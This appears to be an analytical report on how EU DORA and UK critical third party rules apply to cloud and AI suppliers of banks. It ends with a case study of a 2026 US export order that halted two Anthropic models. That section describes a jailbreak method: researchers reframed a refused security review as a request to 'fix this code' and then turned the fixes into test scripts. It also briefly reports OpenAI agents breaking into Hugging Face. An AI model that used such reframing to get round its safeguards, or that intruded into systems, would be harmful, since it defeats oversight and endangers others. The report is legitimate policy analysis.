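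The law firm Morgan Lewis thinks some suppliers missing from the list could arguably meet the criteria. In *DORA*, it points to an outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large part of the web and was not on the list. The outage happened on the day the list came out and made many sites, including ChatGPT, unreachable for hours.

### What the overseer can and cannot do

The lead overseer for each critical supplier is whichever of the three supervisors is responsible for the largest share of its customers' assets. The overseer assesses how the supplier manages the risks it poses to financial firms. The assessment covers security, continuity plans, testing and how easily customers can move their data and software elsewhere.

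| Power | Who holds it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents, contracts and incident reports | Lead overseer | Daily fines if the supplier refuses |
| Investigate and inspect | Lead overseer | Daily fines if the supplier refuses; outside the EU, only with its consent |
| Recommend changes | Lead overseer | The supplier may refuse if it explains why |
| Name a supplier that refuses | Lead overseer | Only if it gives no answer or a poor explanation |
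| Make a firm suspend or end its use of the supplier | The firm's own supervisor | Last resort |

The fines can total at most about half a percent of a supplier's annual worldwide turnover. The overseer can impose them only after the supplier has had at least 30 days to comply, and they can reach 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. A supplier with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, would pay at most €1 million a day, or about €180 million in total.

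The fines enforce only access to information. A supplier that hands over its documents, admits the inspectors and reports on what it has done can reject every recommendation without being fined. The overseer can't order it to change its systems, withdraw a product or keep serving a customer. Morgan Lewis notes that the next sanction is publicity, which a cloud company that sells security to banks would want to avoid. But the company can weigh that embarrassment against the cost of the recommended change.

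The overseer's interest is also limited to services for financial firms. Inspectors would have a good reason to examine an AI developer's internal agents if the agents had access to the computers that serve banks, but not if they were dangerous in some other way. The overseer must try to avoid disrupting the supplier's customers outside finance, and before making a recommendation it gives the supplier 30 days to present evidence of such effects.

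According to DORA's preamble, this arrangement "should not be regarded as a new model" for EU supervision in other areas of financial services.

### When a bank must stop using a supplier

Only a financial firm's own supervisor can order it to stop using a critical supplier. That supervisor is a national authority for most firms and the European Central Bank (ECB) for the largest banks. Article 42 sets out the steps.

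A supplier that receives a recommendation has 60 days to accept it or explain why it will not. The authorities tell the firms they supervise about the risks behind the recommendation, and the firms must take those risks into account. If an authority thinks a bank has not done enough about a risk, it warns the bank that a decision may follow within 60 days. As a last resort, it can then order the bank to suspend some or all of its use of the service until the supplier has dealt with the risk. Where necessary, it can make the bank end the contract. It must give the bank enough time to carry out its exit plan.

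If the supplier and the authority both use their full 60 days, four months pass between the recommendation and the order, and the bank then needs more time to leave. That delay may be acceptable for a weakness in a cloud company's backups, but it would be far too long for a model that was helping attackers break into banks.

The authority must also consider whether a suspension would endanger the bank's operations. This is sensible, but it brings back the too-big-to-fail problem. The more a bank depends on a supplier, the stronger the argument against making the bank stop using it, so suppliers that have made themselves hard to leave benefit most.

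A suspension also restricts only the customers it covers, not the supplier. The supplier can keep serving everyone else, including firms in other EU countries whose authorities decide differently. When authorities differ, the overseer can send them a private, non-binding opinion. A suspension used against an AI developer would not affect its other customers or its internal use. One advantage over a stop order is that a European authority can tell a European bank what it may use without needing power over an American company.

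### How far the rules reach American companies

In January 2026, risk managers questioned how much control DORA's list would give European regulators over companies run from the United States, including cloud providers, even though it names some of these companies' EU subsidiaries (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*).

Under DORA, a critical supplier from outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of its designation, or European financial firms may no longer use it. Lawmakers wanted a company in the EU that would have to pay the fines. For a supplier that earns a lot from European banks, losing them all would cost much more than any fine.

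Still, the subsidiary need not house any important operations. According to the preamble, suppliers may run their services from anywhere in the world. The overseer can inspect a datacentre or head office in the United States only if the supplier consents and the American authorities do not object. If it cannot inspect, it must rely on the documents it has and take the gap into account in its recommendations. The maximum fine depends on the designated supplier's turnover, so if that supplier is a European subsidiary, its parent's revenue may not count.

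The American government might well object to foreign inspectors at an AI developer whose models it considers important to national security. The European supervisors signed a cooperation agreement with their British counterparts in January 2026, but the largest AI developers outside China are American.

### What banks must arrange for themselves

A supplier's designation as critical doesn't relieve a bank of its own duties. For every ICT service that supports a critical or important function, the bank must have an exit plan for leaving the supplier without interrupting its own work. The plan must identify alternatives and describe how to move the bank's data and services to another supplier or back in-house. The bank must test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. It also needs contingency measures to keep operating if the supplier fails.

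The Act also regulates the contracts, which must state where the supplier processes data and how the customer gets its data back if the supplier goes bankrupt or closes the service. For critical or important functions, the supplier must warn the customer of anything that could seriously affect the service, test its own continuity plans, and allow inspections. It must also agree to continue the service for a transition period while the customer moves.

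That last clause shows how much the rules assume that the supplier will cooperate and can still operate. A stop order could take effect within hours and prevent an AI developer from honouring its promise of a transition period. A bank's plan to switch AI models over six months while the old one keeps running would not work if the old model were halted. To prepare for that, the bank would have to get an alternative ready in advance, for example by running some of its past cases through a rival model and comparing the answers. It could also keep an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on its own computers for its most urgent work.

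DORA does not limit how heavily banks can rely on one supplier. Before signing a contract, a bank must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the bank already relies on it for other important work, and must weigh the benefits and costs of alternatives. Lawmakers considered strict caps but decided they might hinder business and restrict the freedom to make contracts.

The weakness of this approach is that a bank weighs mostly its own costs. Suppose a second supplier would cost a bank €20 million a year and save it €12 million a year in expected losses from outages. Suppose it would also save other firms €15 million a year, because the bank could keep paying them during outages. The second supplier would prevent €27 million of losses for €20 million, but the bank would sensibly decline it because the bank's own savings are only €12 million. If every bank makes the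 same calculation, they can all end up with the same few suppliers without breaking any rules.

### The outage of October 2025

AWS had a long failure in its datacentres in northern Virginia on 20 October 2025, four weeks before the supervisors put it on the list. An automated system had erased the internet address of a database service, so other software could no longer find it. Amazon restored the address within about three hours, but the backlog and knock-on faults extended the disruption to about 15 hours. Customers of Lloyds Bank in Britain had trouble reaching their accounts, and the trading apps Coinbase and Robinhood went down.

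Concentration did damage by making outages happen at the same time, not necessarily by making them more frequent. A bank that ran all its own computers might have had more outages. If ten payment companies each lose one day a year on different days, a shop can always use one of the other nine, but if they all lose the same day, the shop can't take payments that day. Each company has still lost only one day that year, so its own record looks no worse.

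Customers could switch to another AWS region only if they already had a working copy of their systems there. Some others did not need the Virginia datacentres at all. But some worldwide AWS functions, such as changes to access permissions, also depended on Virginia, so running elsewhere did not protect a company completely. Moving to a rival cloud company usually takes months, and few customers would start a move because of a fault that engineers expected to fix the same day. Exit plans were therefore of little use, but the contingency measures that the Act also requires did help.

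A halt of an AI developer would begin as suddenly as an outage but might last as long as a supplier's closure. Customers would need a replacement that works within hours and is good enough to use for months.

In June 2026, the first annual report on incidents under DORA attributed a third of ICT failures to third parties, according to Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026). The ECB, which looked only at euro area banks, attributed about one in five cyber incidents to third parties, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks*. Neither figure shows how many of these failures began at the 19 critical suppliers, or how much damage they did. The ECB found that most major incidents had limited impact and that none had yet threatened the euro area's banking system as a whole.

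The ECB also sees an advantage in large suppliers, which may get early access to the most advanced AI models and have the experts to defend their customers with them. A bank that spread its work over several smaller suppliers might lose some of that protection.

### Would an AI developer qualify?

On 2 December 2026 the three supervisors held a conference in Paris on how the oversight is working. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that Marc Andries, the joint oversight director for DORA, and other officials indicated that dedicated AI developers are likely to meet the criteria in future. They set no date, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the list. Andries also indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. The Act lets suppliers apply for designation, and they must get an answer within six months.

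MetLife went to court to escape designation, but AI companies might ask for it. Being examined by a regulator may help them sell to cautious banks. Morgan Lewis expects designated suppliers to argue that official oversight should reassure their customers, who could then rely less on their own checks. DORA's duties are also much lighter than those MetLife feared. Companies that want to join a regime probably do not expect it to restrict them much, though the sales benefit may also attract them.

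Anthropic would probably meet the second criterion most easily, because that criterion counts systemically important institutions and so requires only a modest number of large customers.

The third depends on what the banks do with the models. If a bank's programmers use Claude, Anthropic's model, to write software, a week without it would slow them down but payments would still go through. If Claude decides which payments to hold back as possible fraud, an outage would stop a critical function within minutes. Banks can move from the first kind of use to the second without signing a new contract, so supervisors could be late to notice.

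OpenAI and Google sell models of similar ability, which counts against designation under the Act's substitutability criterion. But that criterion also covers the cost, time and risk of switching, and a bank that has built and tested its fraud checks around one model would have to repeat much of that work to use another.

The number of customers is harder to establish, because many banks reach Anthropic's models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whose cloud businesses are all on the list. These banks' contracts are with the cloud company, so the register may show Amazon where a bank depends on Anthropic. Indirect reliance counts only where the cloud company subcontracts work to the developer. It is unclear whether a cloud company running a copy of the model in its own datacentres counts as subcontracting.

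Under this arrangement, the copies at Amazon could keep running if Anthropic's own computers broke down. But a serious flaw in the model would be in every copy, and an order to withdraw it could cover them all. A bank that buys the same model from two cloud companies has two suppliers in its register but would then lose the model from both at once. The ECB has advised financial firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and to prepare fallbacks with several of them, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. If the model were halted, the fallback would have to be a different developer's model.

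The overseers can start on this problem without designating the developer. They can ask the listed cloud companies which outside models they offer to banks, and recommend contract terms that make it easier to replace one model with another. They can also recommend against using a subcontractor from outside the EU if it poses a clear and serious risk to financial stability. Designating the developer would give them direct access to its documents and, with its consent, to its American offices. They could then examine how easily customers can move their instructions, test cases and specially trained models to a competitor, which matters more in a halt than most of what the inspectors would look at.

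All of this would help only the financial sector. DORA doesn't require registers or exit plans from hospitals, government offices and factories that use the same models, so an authority that used the Act to estimate the effects of halting Anthropic would see only the effects on finance. Britain's separate regime also covers suppliers to finance. The Treasury had designated nine suppliers under it by mid-November 2026, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026).

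## The UK's critical third parties regime

Unlike the EU's overseers, British regulators can give binding orders to critical suppliers. Parliament created this power in 2023 by adding a chapter on "critical third parties" to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) share the power. Their rules took effect in January 2025 but applied to nobody for the first 18 months, because the Treasury had not yet designated a supplier.

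### How the Treasury chooses a supplier

The Treasury may designate a supplier only if it thinks that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. It must consider how much essential activities depend on the services, and how many firms, and what kinds, use them. The Act sets no numerical thresholds. Like the Basel score, the test considers how much damage a disruption would do, not how likely one is, so a British supplier could not repeat MetLife's main argument.

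The regulators usually start the process with a recommendation. According to the Bank of England's *The Regulators’ approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024), they look at how many firms use the supplier, how important those firms are, and how trouble with the service could spread. They may also consider whether customers have an alternative with enough capacity. Capacity would matter for AI because a rival developer could probably take on one bank at short notice but might not cope with fifty at once.

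A designation should take about six months, according to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024). The supplier usually has three months to respond, and the Treasury expects to decide within another three. The US designation of MetLife took nearly three times as long as those six months. Neither House of Parliament debates or approves the Treasury's decision.

### The first four suppliers

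The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited and Oracle Corporation UK Limited. Five more suppliers, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, have since been designated.

Each entry is a single company within a larger group. The regulators can demand information from the rest of the group, but they can enforce their rules only against the listed company. If a fault began at an American parent, they could ask the parent what had happened but could order only the listed company to act.

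The duties also apply mainly to "systemic" services, those whose disruption could threaten the financial system. The Treasury tells the supplier which of its services count. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* that these will often be only some of the services a firm buys. Most of the rules could therefore fail to cover an AI model that a bank rents from a designated cloud company. However, the regulators can ask about a service that could become systemic if firms adopt it quickly, and AI models fit that description well.

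### What a critical supplier must do

The Bank of England (2024) and the other two regulators issued matching rules, six of which are broad principles. A supplier must act with integrity, use skill and care, be prudent, manage risk effectively, run its affairs responsibly, and be open with the regulators. The last principle covers everything the supplier sells to financial firms and requires it to disclose anything the regulators would reasonably expect to hear about. An AI developer that discovered a dangerous flaw in a model it sold to banks would have to report it.

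Eight requirements are more specific and come with deadlines and tests. The supplier must assess its own compliance within three months of designation and every year after that. Within 12 months it must map the people, technology and subcontractors behind each systemic service, and the ways they depend on one another. This mapping resembles the search for hidden dependencies that goes into a living will. Within the same 12 months it must write a plan for handling incidents and rehearse it with a representative sample of customers, then hold another rehearsal at least every two years. For the first four suppliers, the 12 months end in July 2027.

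The supplier must also set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each systemic service and regularly test whether it could stay within that limit in severe but plausible circumstances. When a serious incident happens, it must tell the regulators and the affected firms as soon as practicable what has gone wrong and how long recovery should take. It must then send updates as the situation changes and a final report afterwards. "Disruption" includes cases where a service runs but does not perform as intended, so a supplier might have to report that a model kept answering but answered badly.

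The duty closest to a shutdown plan requires the supplier to have arrangements for ending each systemic service in an orderly way "for any reason", for transferring it to someone else where possible, and for returning customers' data. An order to halt an AI model would be one such reason. The required scenario tests check whether a supplier can keep a service going, but no rule requires it to rehearse ending one. If the model itself were dangerous, customers could take away only their data, instructions and test cases.

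### Four hours against ten days

The rules for suppliers work alongside older rules for their customers. British banks and insurers must identify their important services and set an impact tolerance for each, meaning the longest interruption they judge bearable. They must then show they can stay within that limit when something goes badly wrong.

Suppose a bank can tolerate four hours without screening payments for fraud, and its AI supplier's service fails. Connecting and testing a rival's model takes ten days. Even if the bank starts at once, it must screen payments some other way from the fourth hour until the new model is ready, 236 hours later.

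A bank that can no longer use its AI fraud model might return to its old fixed rules, such as holding every large payment to a new recipient. Suppose the model flagged 2,000 payments a day and an investigator needed six minutes to check each one. That is 200 hours of work, or about 29 people working seven hours a day. If the cruder fixed rules flag 10,000 payments a day, the bank would need about 143 people. With 30 investigators, it could check 2,100 payments a day, and after ten days 79,000 would be waiting. The bank could release those payments unchecked, but then it would no longer be screening them for fraud.

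On paper, the bank had a fallback that started within four hours. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that a fallback without enough resources behind it is no protection, and gives the similar example of a bank that replaces its fixed rules with a model. If the model fails, the bank can continue the service at a lower standard if it has kept the rules working and has enough staff, but it loses the service if it has scrapped the rules and has no other way to do the work. Shelby's cases are invented, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how many banks have it.

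The supplier's limit may not match the bank's. The regulators had proposed that a supplier should, as far as possible, make its limit compatible with its customers' impact tolerances, but they dropped this after consulting the industry, according to the Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024). An AI supplier could therefore allow itself 12 hours to recover. It must tell the bank its limit, so the bank would know that it needs a fallback from the fourth hour to the twelfth. A fallback built for those eight hours would be far too short for a ten-day halt.

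Inaccurate answers are harder to plan for than an outage. If the model stays online but begins to miss half the frauds, a tolerance measured only in hours of downtime is never exceeded. Shelby wants firms to decide in advance how inaccurate a model may become before they treat it as having failed. This is difficult when an outside developer owns the model and can change it without notice.

Shelby argues more broadly that AI belongs under these resilience rules. Most AI governance deals with whether a system is safe, fair and well documented, while resilience rules deal with whether a service would survive without it. In many firms, different teams handle these two areas and do not share records, so a model can pass every quality check even though nobody has worked out how the bank would operate without it. The FCA already holds that its resilience rules apply to AI as to any other technology,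 so closing this gap needs better practice more than new law.

### Could the regulators order a supplier to stop?

The power of direction comes closest to a stop order. A regulator may instruct a critical supplier in writing to do or refrain from doing something if this appears necessary or expedient to advance the regulator's objectives, even if the supplier has broken no rule. A direction can take effect immediately if the regulator reasonably considers that necessary, and the supplier can challenge it before a tribunal. If the purpose is to reduce a threat to the stability or integrity of the financial system, the supplier and its staff are not liable for damages for obeying in good faith, unless they breach human rights law. This protection would give an AI developer less reason to resist a direction to cut off its British banking customers.

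After a supplier breaks a rule, a regulator can also publish a notice that bars it from serving financial firms, bars firms from using it, or sets conditions on either. The regulator must first be satisfied that the notice will not threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. But the Treasury can designate a supplier only if it thinks that disruption to the supplier's services could threaten that stability or confidence, so a sudden and complete ban would be very hard to justify unless customers already had a working alternative. The regulators could more easily ban new contracts or limit less important services. They can also publish a statement that a supplier has broken a rule, but the chapter on critical suppliers does not provide for fines.

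A direction is not subject to the same condition about stability, so a regulator could use one to halt a critical service if it judged that letting the service continue would be worse. It is much more doubtful that a direction could cover an AI developer's internal use. The Act lets a regulator direct a supplier to refrain from "anything", but only for the regulator's own purposes, such as financial stability and consumer protection. The Treasury describes the oversight as limited to systemic services for finance. If a developer's AI agents were breaking into British banks, a regulator could plausibly argue that financial stability required it to halt them. But the direction would bind only the designated company, which might be a European sales subsidiary with no control over a laboratory in California.

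These powers apply only to suppliers that the Treasury has designated. By contrast, the Bank of England needed no designation to act on the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. If an AI developer had not been designated, the regulators would have to put pressure on the banks that use it or wait for the Treasury to designate it.

| | EU (DORA) | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | European supervisors | Treasury, usually on the regulators' recommendation |
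| Test | Four criteria, with numerical thresholds | Treasury's opinion that a disruption could threaten the financial system |
| Suppliers designated | 19 in the first list | 4 at first, 9 by mid-November 2026 |
| Instructions to the supplier | Recommendations, which it may refuse with reasons | Binding rules and directions |
| Penalties for the supplier | Fines for withholding information; publicity | Publicity; bans and limits on supplying financial firms |
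| Who can make banks leave | Each bank's own supervisor | Any of the three regulators, for all firms at once |
| Suppliers based abroad | Must set up an EU subsidiary | Must give a UK address for official documents |

### Whether to add AI developers

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The committee also accused the authorities of taking a risky "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. FIN's *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026) reports that the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA rejected that description in April, saying that existing rules already apply to AI. The Treasury added that it expected to make its first designation decisions by the end of the year.

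In July the Treasury named the four cloud companies, following the part of the recommendation about cloud providers but not the part about AI developers. Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, welcomed the step and said there might come a time to consider designating specific AI firms. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026), the committee wants the government to watch the question closely. The Treasury expects to designate more suppliers but intends to keep the list small.

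One reason to wait is that banks may not yet depend on these models enough to meet the legal test. In a Bank of England and FCA survey published in November 2024, which Shelby cites, about three-quarters of firms used AI, but large general-purpose models made up only about a sixth of the uses. That survey is two years old, and a count of uses does not show which ones would stop payments if they failed. The Mills Review, an independent study for the FCA, predicts that much of the critical infrastructure of financial services will run on AI by 2030. If that is right, the Treasury will have to act before the dependence becomes obvious, because a newly designated developer has a year to prepare its map and incident plan.

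In May 2026 the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA issued a joint statement on frontier AI that focused on attacks. As Shelby describes it, they warned that frontier models can already hack better than a skilled human, and asked firms to fix weaknesses faster, watch their suppliers more closely and improve their ability to recover. The statement added no new rules and did not resolve the problem that a model attacking banks may come from the same developer as the model screening their payments. Regulators would then have the strongest reason to halt the developer when the banks most needed its model for defence.

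Designation could make banks more dependent on an AI developer if its only effect were to make the developer more reliable. Banks might then use its models for more of their important work and neglect their fallbacks, even though the Treasury says designation is not a judgement on a supplier's quality.

The regulators can learn about AI developers without designating them. A critical supplier must take reasonable steps to ensure that any subcontractor essential to a systemic service cooperates and gives the regulators access to relevant information. If the regulators treated Amazon's supply of Claude to banks as part of such a service, Amazon would have to seek that cooperation from Anthropic. From 18 March 2027, new rules will also require financial firms to report their incidents and important suppliers, which should help the regulators decide which suppliers to recommend for designation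 next.

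## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to restrict two Anthropic models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that evening, and the one on public sale stayed offline for almost three weeks.

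### From release to withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on public sale with strong safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that would use it to defend computer systems.

| Date and time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury Secretary that Amazon has found a way around Fable 5's safeguards |
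| Friday 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's directive |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| Friday 26 June | The department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| Tuesday 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| Wednesday 1 July | Fable 5 returns to public sale |

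The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday before the directive arrived. In POLITICO's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), officials said they had spent hours urging Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei asked for more time and information but promised nothing. A person close to Anthropic said that nobody had asked the company to cooperate and that officials had set a deadline without explaining the threat.

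The 90 minutes passed without a withdrawal. The written directive, which carried a warning of criminal and civil penalties, took effect within five hours, even though Anthropic publicly disagreed with it.

Officials had also decided quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told Congress that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, as Seay reports. Under DORA, a supplier would have had 60 days just to answer a recommendation.

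### The dispute over the danger

The government's case started from Anthropic's warnings. In April the company had restricted an earlier Mythos model to selected firms, saying it could wreak havoc in the wrong hands. Fable 5 relied on safeguards to keep the same kind of hacking ability from the public, so a way around them would be a serious problem.

Amazon's researchers had found such a method, known as a jailbreak. White House officials consulted the National Security Agency about the findings and felt they had proof, according to POLITICO. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials. Several officials mostly blamed Anthropic's response. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Amodei had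 refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

The government already had doubts about Anthropic's judgement. It had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. The additions included a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms firm when officials asked. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale, according to Herrera and Nolan.

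Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and had uncovered only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It said testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock the model's hacking abilities broadly. Anthropic doubted that any developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it argued that withdrawing every model with a narrow one would stop almost all new releases.

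Anthropic also objected to the procedure. The letter gave no details of the danger, and a source close to the company told Axios that the government had known about the planned release and had not objected. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

The published technical evidence mostly supports Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and has read Amazon's report. She says the researchers gave several models code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code." They then turned its repairs into test scripts through several manual steps.

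Anthropic later repeated the work with weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Many of them found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report.

However, Moussouris received the report from Anthropic, which also made the comparison. A failed safeguard can matter even if its first known result is harmless, because the next user might get further with the same trick. To settle the question, Mowshowitz suggests testing whether the trick makes Fable exploit a flaw in real, unrepaired software that Mythos can exploit and weaker models cannot. The officials who spoke to reporters did not describe any such result.

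A small chance of serious harm is enough to justify a pause that does little damage, so officials may have been right to order one even if the jailbreak was trivial. That argument weakens each day after they have had the chance to check the jailbreak, and Fable 5 stayed offline for 18 more days.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model anywhere or releasing it to any "foreign person", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It did not tell Anthropic to shut the models down. American export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so Anthropic needed a licence to give a Canadian engineer access in Seattle, just as it would in Toronto.

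The requirement took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Checking was even harder when people used the models through a business customer's product. If a company in Ohio built Fable 5 into a program used by 400 hospitals, Anthropic would see one American customer and couldn't tell which nurse was typing or what passport the nurse held. The only sure way to comply that evening was to cut off all users.

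The government seems to have intended this. When Amodei told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the order meant Anthropic couldn't have the model out, Lutnick answered, "That's the point", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes.

Some AI laws let authorities withdraw a model, but an American executive order of 2 June had set up only voluntary testing before release, so officials turned to export law. Export law suited the purpose poorly. Commerce Secretary Lutnick relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that nobody had used these grounds before to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide. The Commerce Department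 had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive on 23 June, a week before the department lifted it. Anthropic negotiated instead. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that the directive's legal backing was novel and uncertain, because a user who sends a question to Fable 5 never sees the model's weights or code. A developer facing the loss of its main product might have kept the service running and made that argument in court. Anthropic's quick compliance is therefore weak evidence of how a developer would react to an order that threatened its survival.

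### What the order left running

Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online, and customers could keep using them under their existing contracts. The directive did not require Anthropic to delete the two withdrawn models, so the company could restore Fable 5 a day after the controls ended.

The halt covered the copies that other companies sold. Anthropic had to restore Fable 5 separately on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and customers there waited longer.

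The directive barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models, which many of them needed for their work, according to Axios. The licence requirement did not apply to American staff, and Anthropic announced only that it had disabled the models for customers. As far as the public record shows, Americans at the company could still use both models internally, and the training of new models could continue. NDTV's *US order on AI models leaves Anthropic workers confused* reports that nearly a week after the order, many employees still had little idea why the government had acted.

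An order like this would be a poor way to stop a dangerous system inside a laboratory. The agents that broke into Hugging Face the following month belonged to OpenAI, an American company, and had no nationality themselves. Mayer Brown thinks the directive, read broadly, could require licences for foreign staff who develop or maintain AI systems, which might seriously slow a laboratory with many foreign researchers. Even then, it would not require anyone to switch off a running agent. *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, from the Center for AI Safety, suggests that a government willing to block models with hacking abilities could also prohibit companies from fully automating AI development, but this would require a different order.

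### How the models came back

The directive applied "until further notice" and set no test Anthropic could pass to end it. Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend and met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June, but by Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement. Mowshowitz reported soon afterwards that prediction markets put the chance of the models being back by 1 July at about 55%. Customers had little other information when deciding whether to wait or to rebuild their software around another model.

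On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick found appropriate safeguards in place and cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, probably because it had few users and the government could check each one.

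Fable 5 returned after Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for danger. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these promises extended cooperation that had begun nearly two years earlier.

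These terms replaced a complete halt with a selective one, in which the public could use the model and only suspect requests went to an older one. If Anthropic had been able to do this on 12 June, officials could have ordered a much smaller interruption. Developers can build and test such switches in advance, separating users by country, customer or type of request. However, a switch that depends on the model's safeguards does not help when officials doubt those safeguards.

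The government and Anthropic also had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's method would score very low on the first measure. A government could use a similar scale to decide when to order a stop, as long as the companies being judged did not write it alone.

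The government kept control over access to frontier models after the export order ended. On 17 July, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of partners who get their models early, while the White House described participation as voluntary (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

### What customers lost

Law firms and journalists described the disruption in June but did not measure it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that sales platforms, programming tools and automated agents built on the models might stop working. It advised companies to find every program that called Fable 5, directly or indirectly, and redirect it to another model. Even companies switching to Opus 4.8 might first have to check their promises to customers, data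 rules and testing procedures.

Mythos 5's users lost a tool for finding flaws in critical systems. The British government asked for an exemption, and the US government refused, according to Mowshowitz. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that companies were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States and setting up open-weight models. Those contracts cost money but make the next halt less damaging.

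After Fable 5 returned, some customers complained that it now refused basic biology questions and restricted more programming tasks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

Most customers probably lost little, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Few companies can rebuild an important process around a new model in that time, and those that tried could still use Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The order shows that a government can get a new model withdrawn within hours, but a model that banks and hospitals had used for a year would be much harder to remove. It also shows that financial size alone does not protect a developer. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and the company was preparing to go public, yet officials acted within about a day of hearing from Amazon.

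Researchers have studied an earlier loss of access, Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, when the service was only a few months old. A ban is useful for research because it affects everyone at once, whereas people who adopt a new tool choose when to start and may differ from those who don't.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares the change in Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for storing and publishing code, with the change among programmers elsewhere over the same days. For example, if an Italian programmer's chance of publishing a new version of a program fell from 10% to 4%, while the chance elsewhere fell from 10% to 9%, the ban would account for five of the six percentage points, which is half the original chance.

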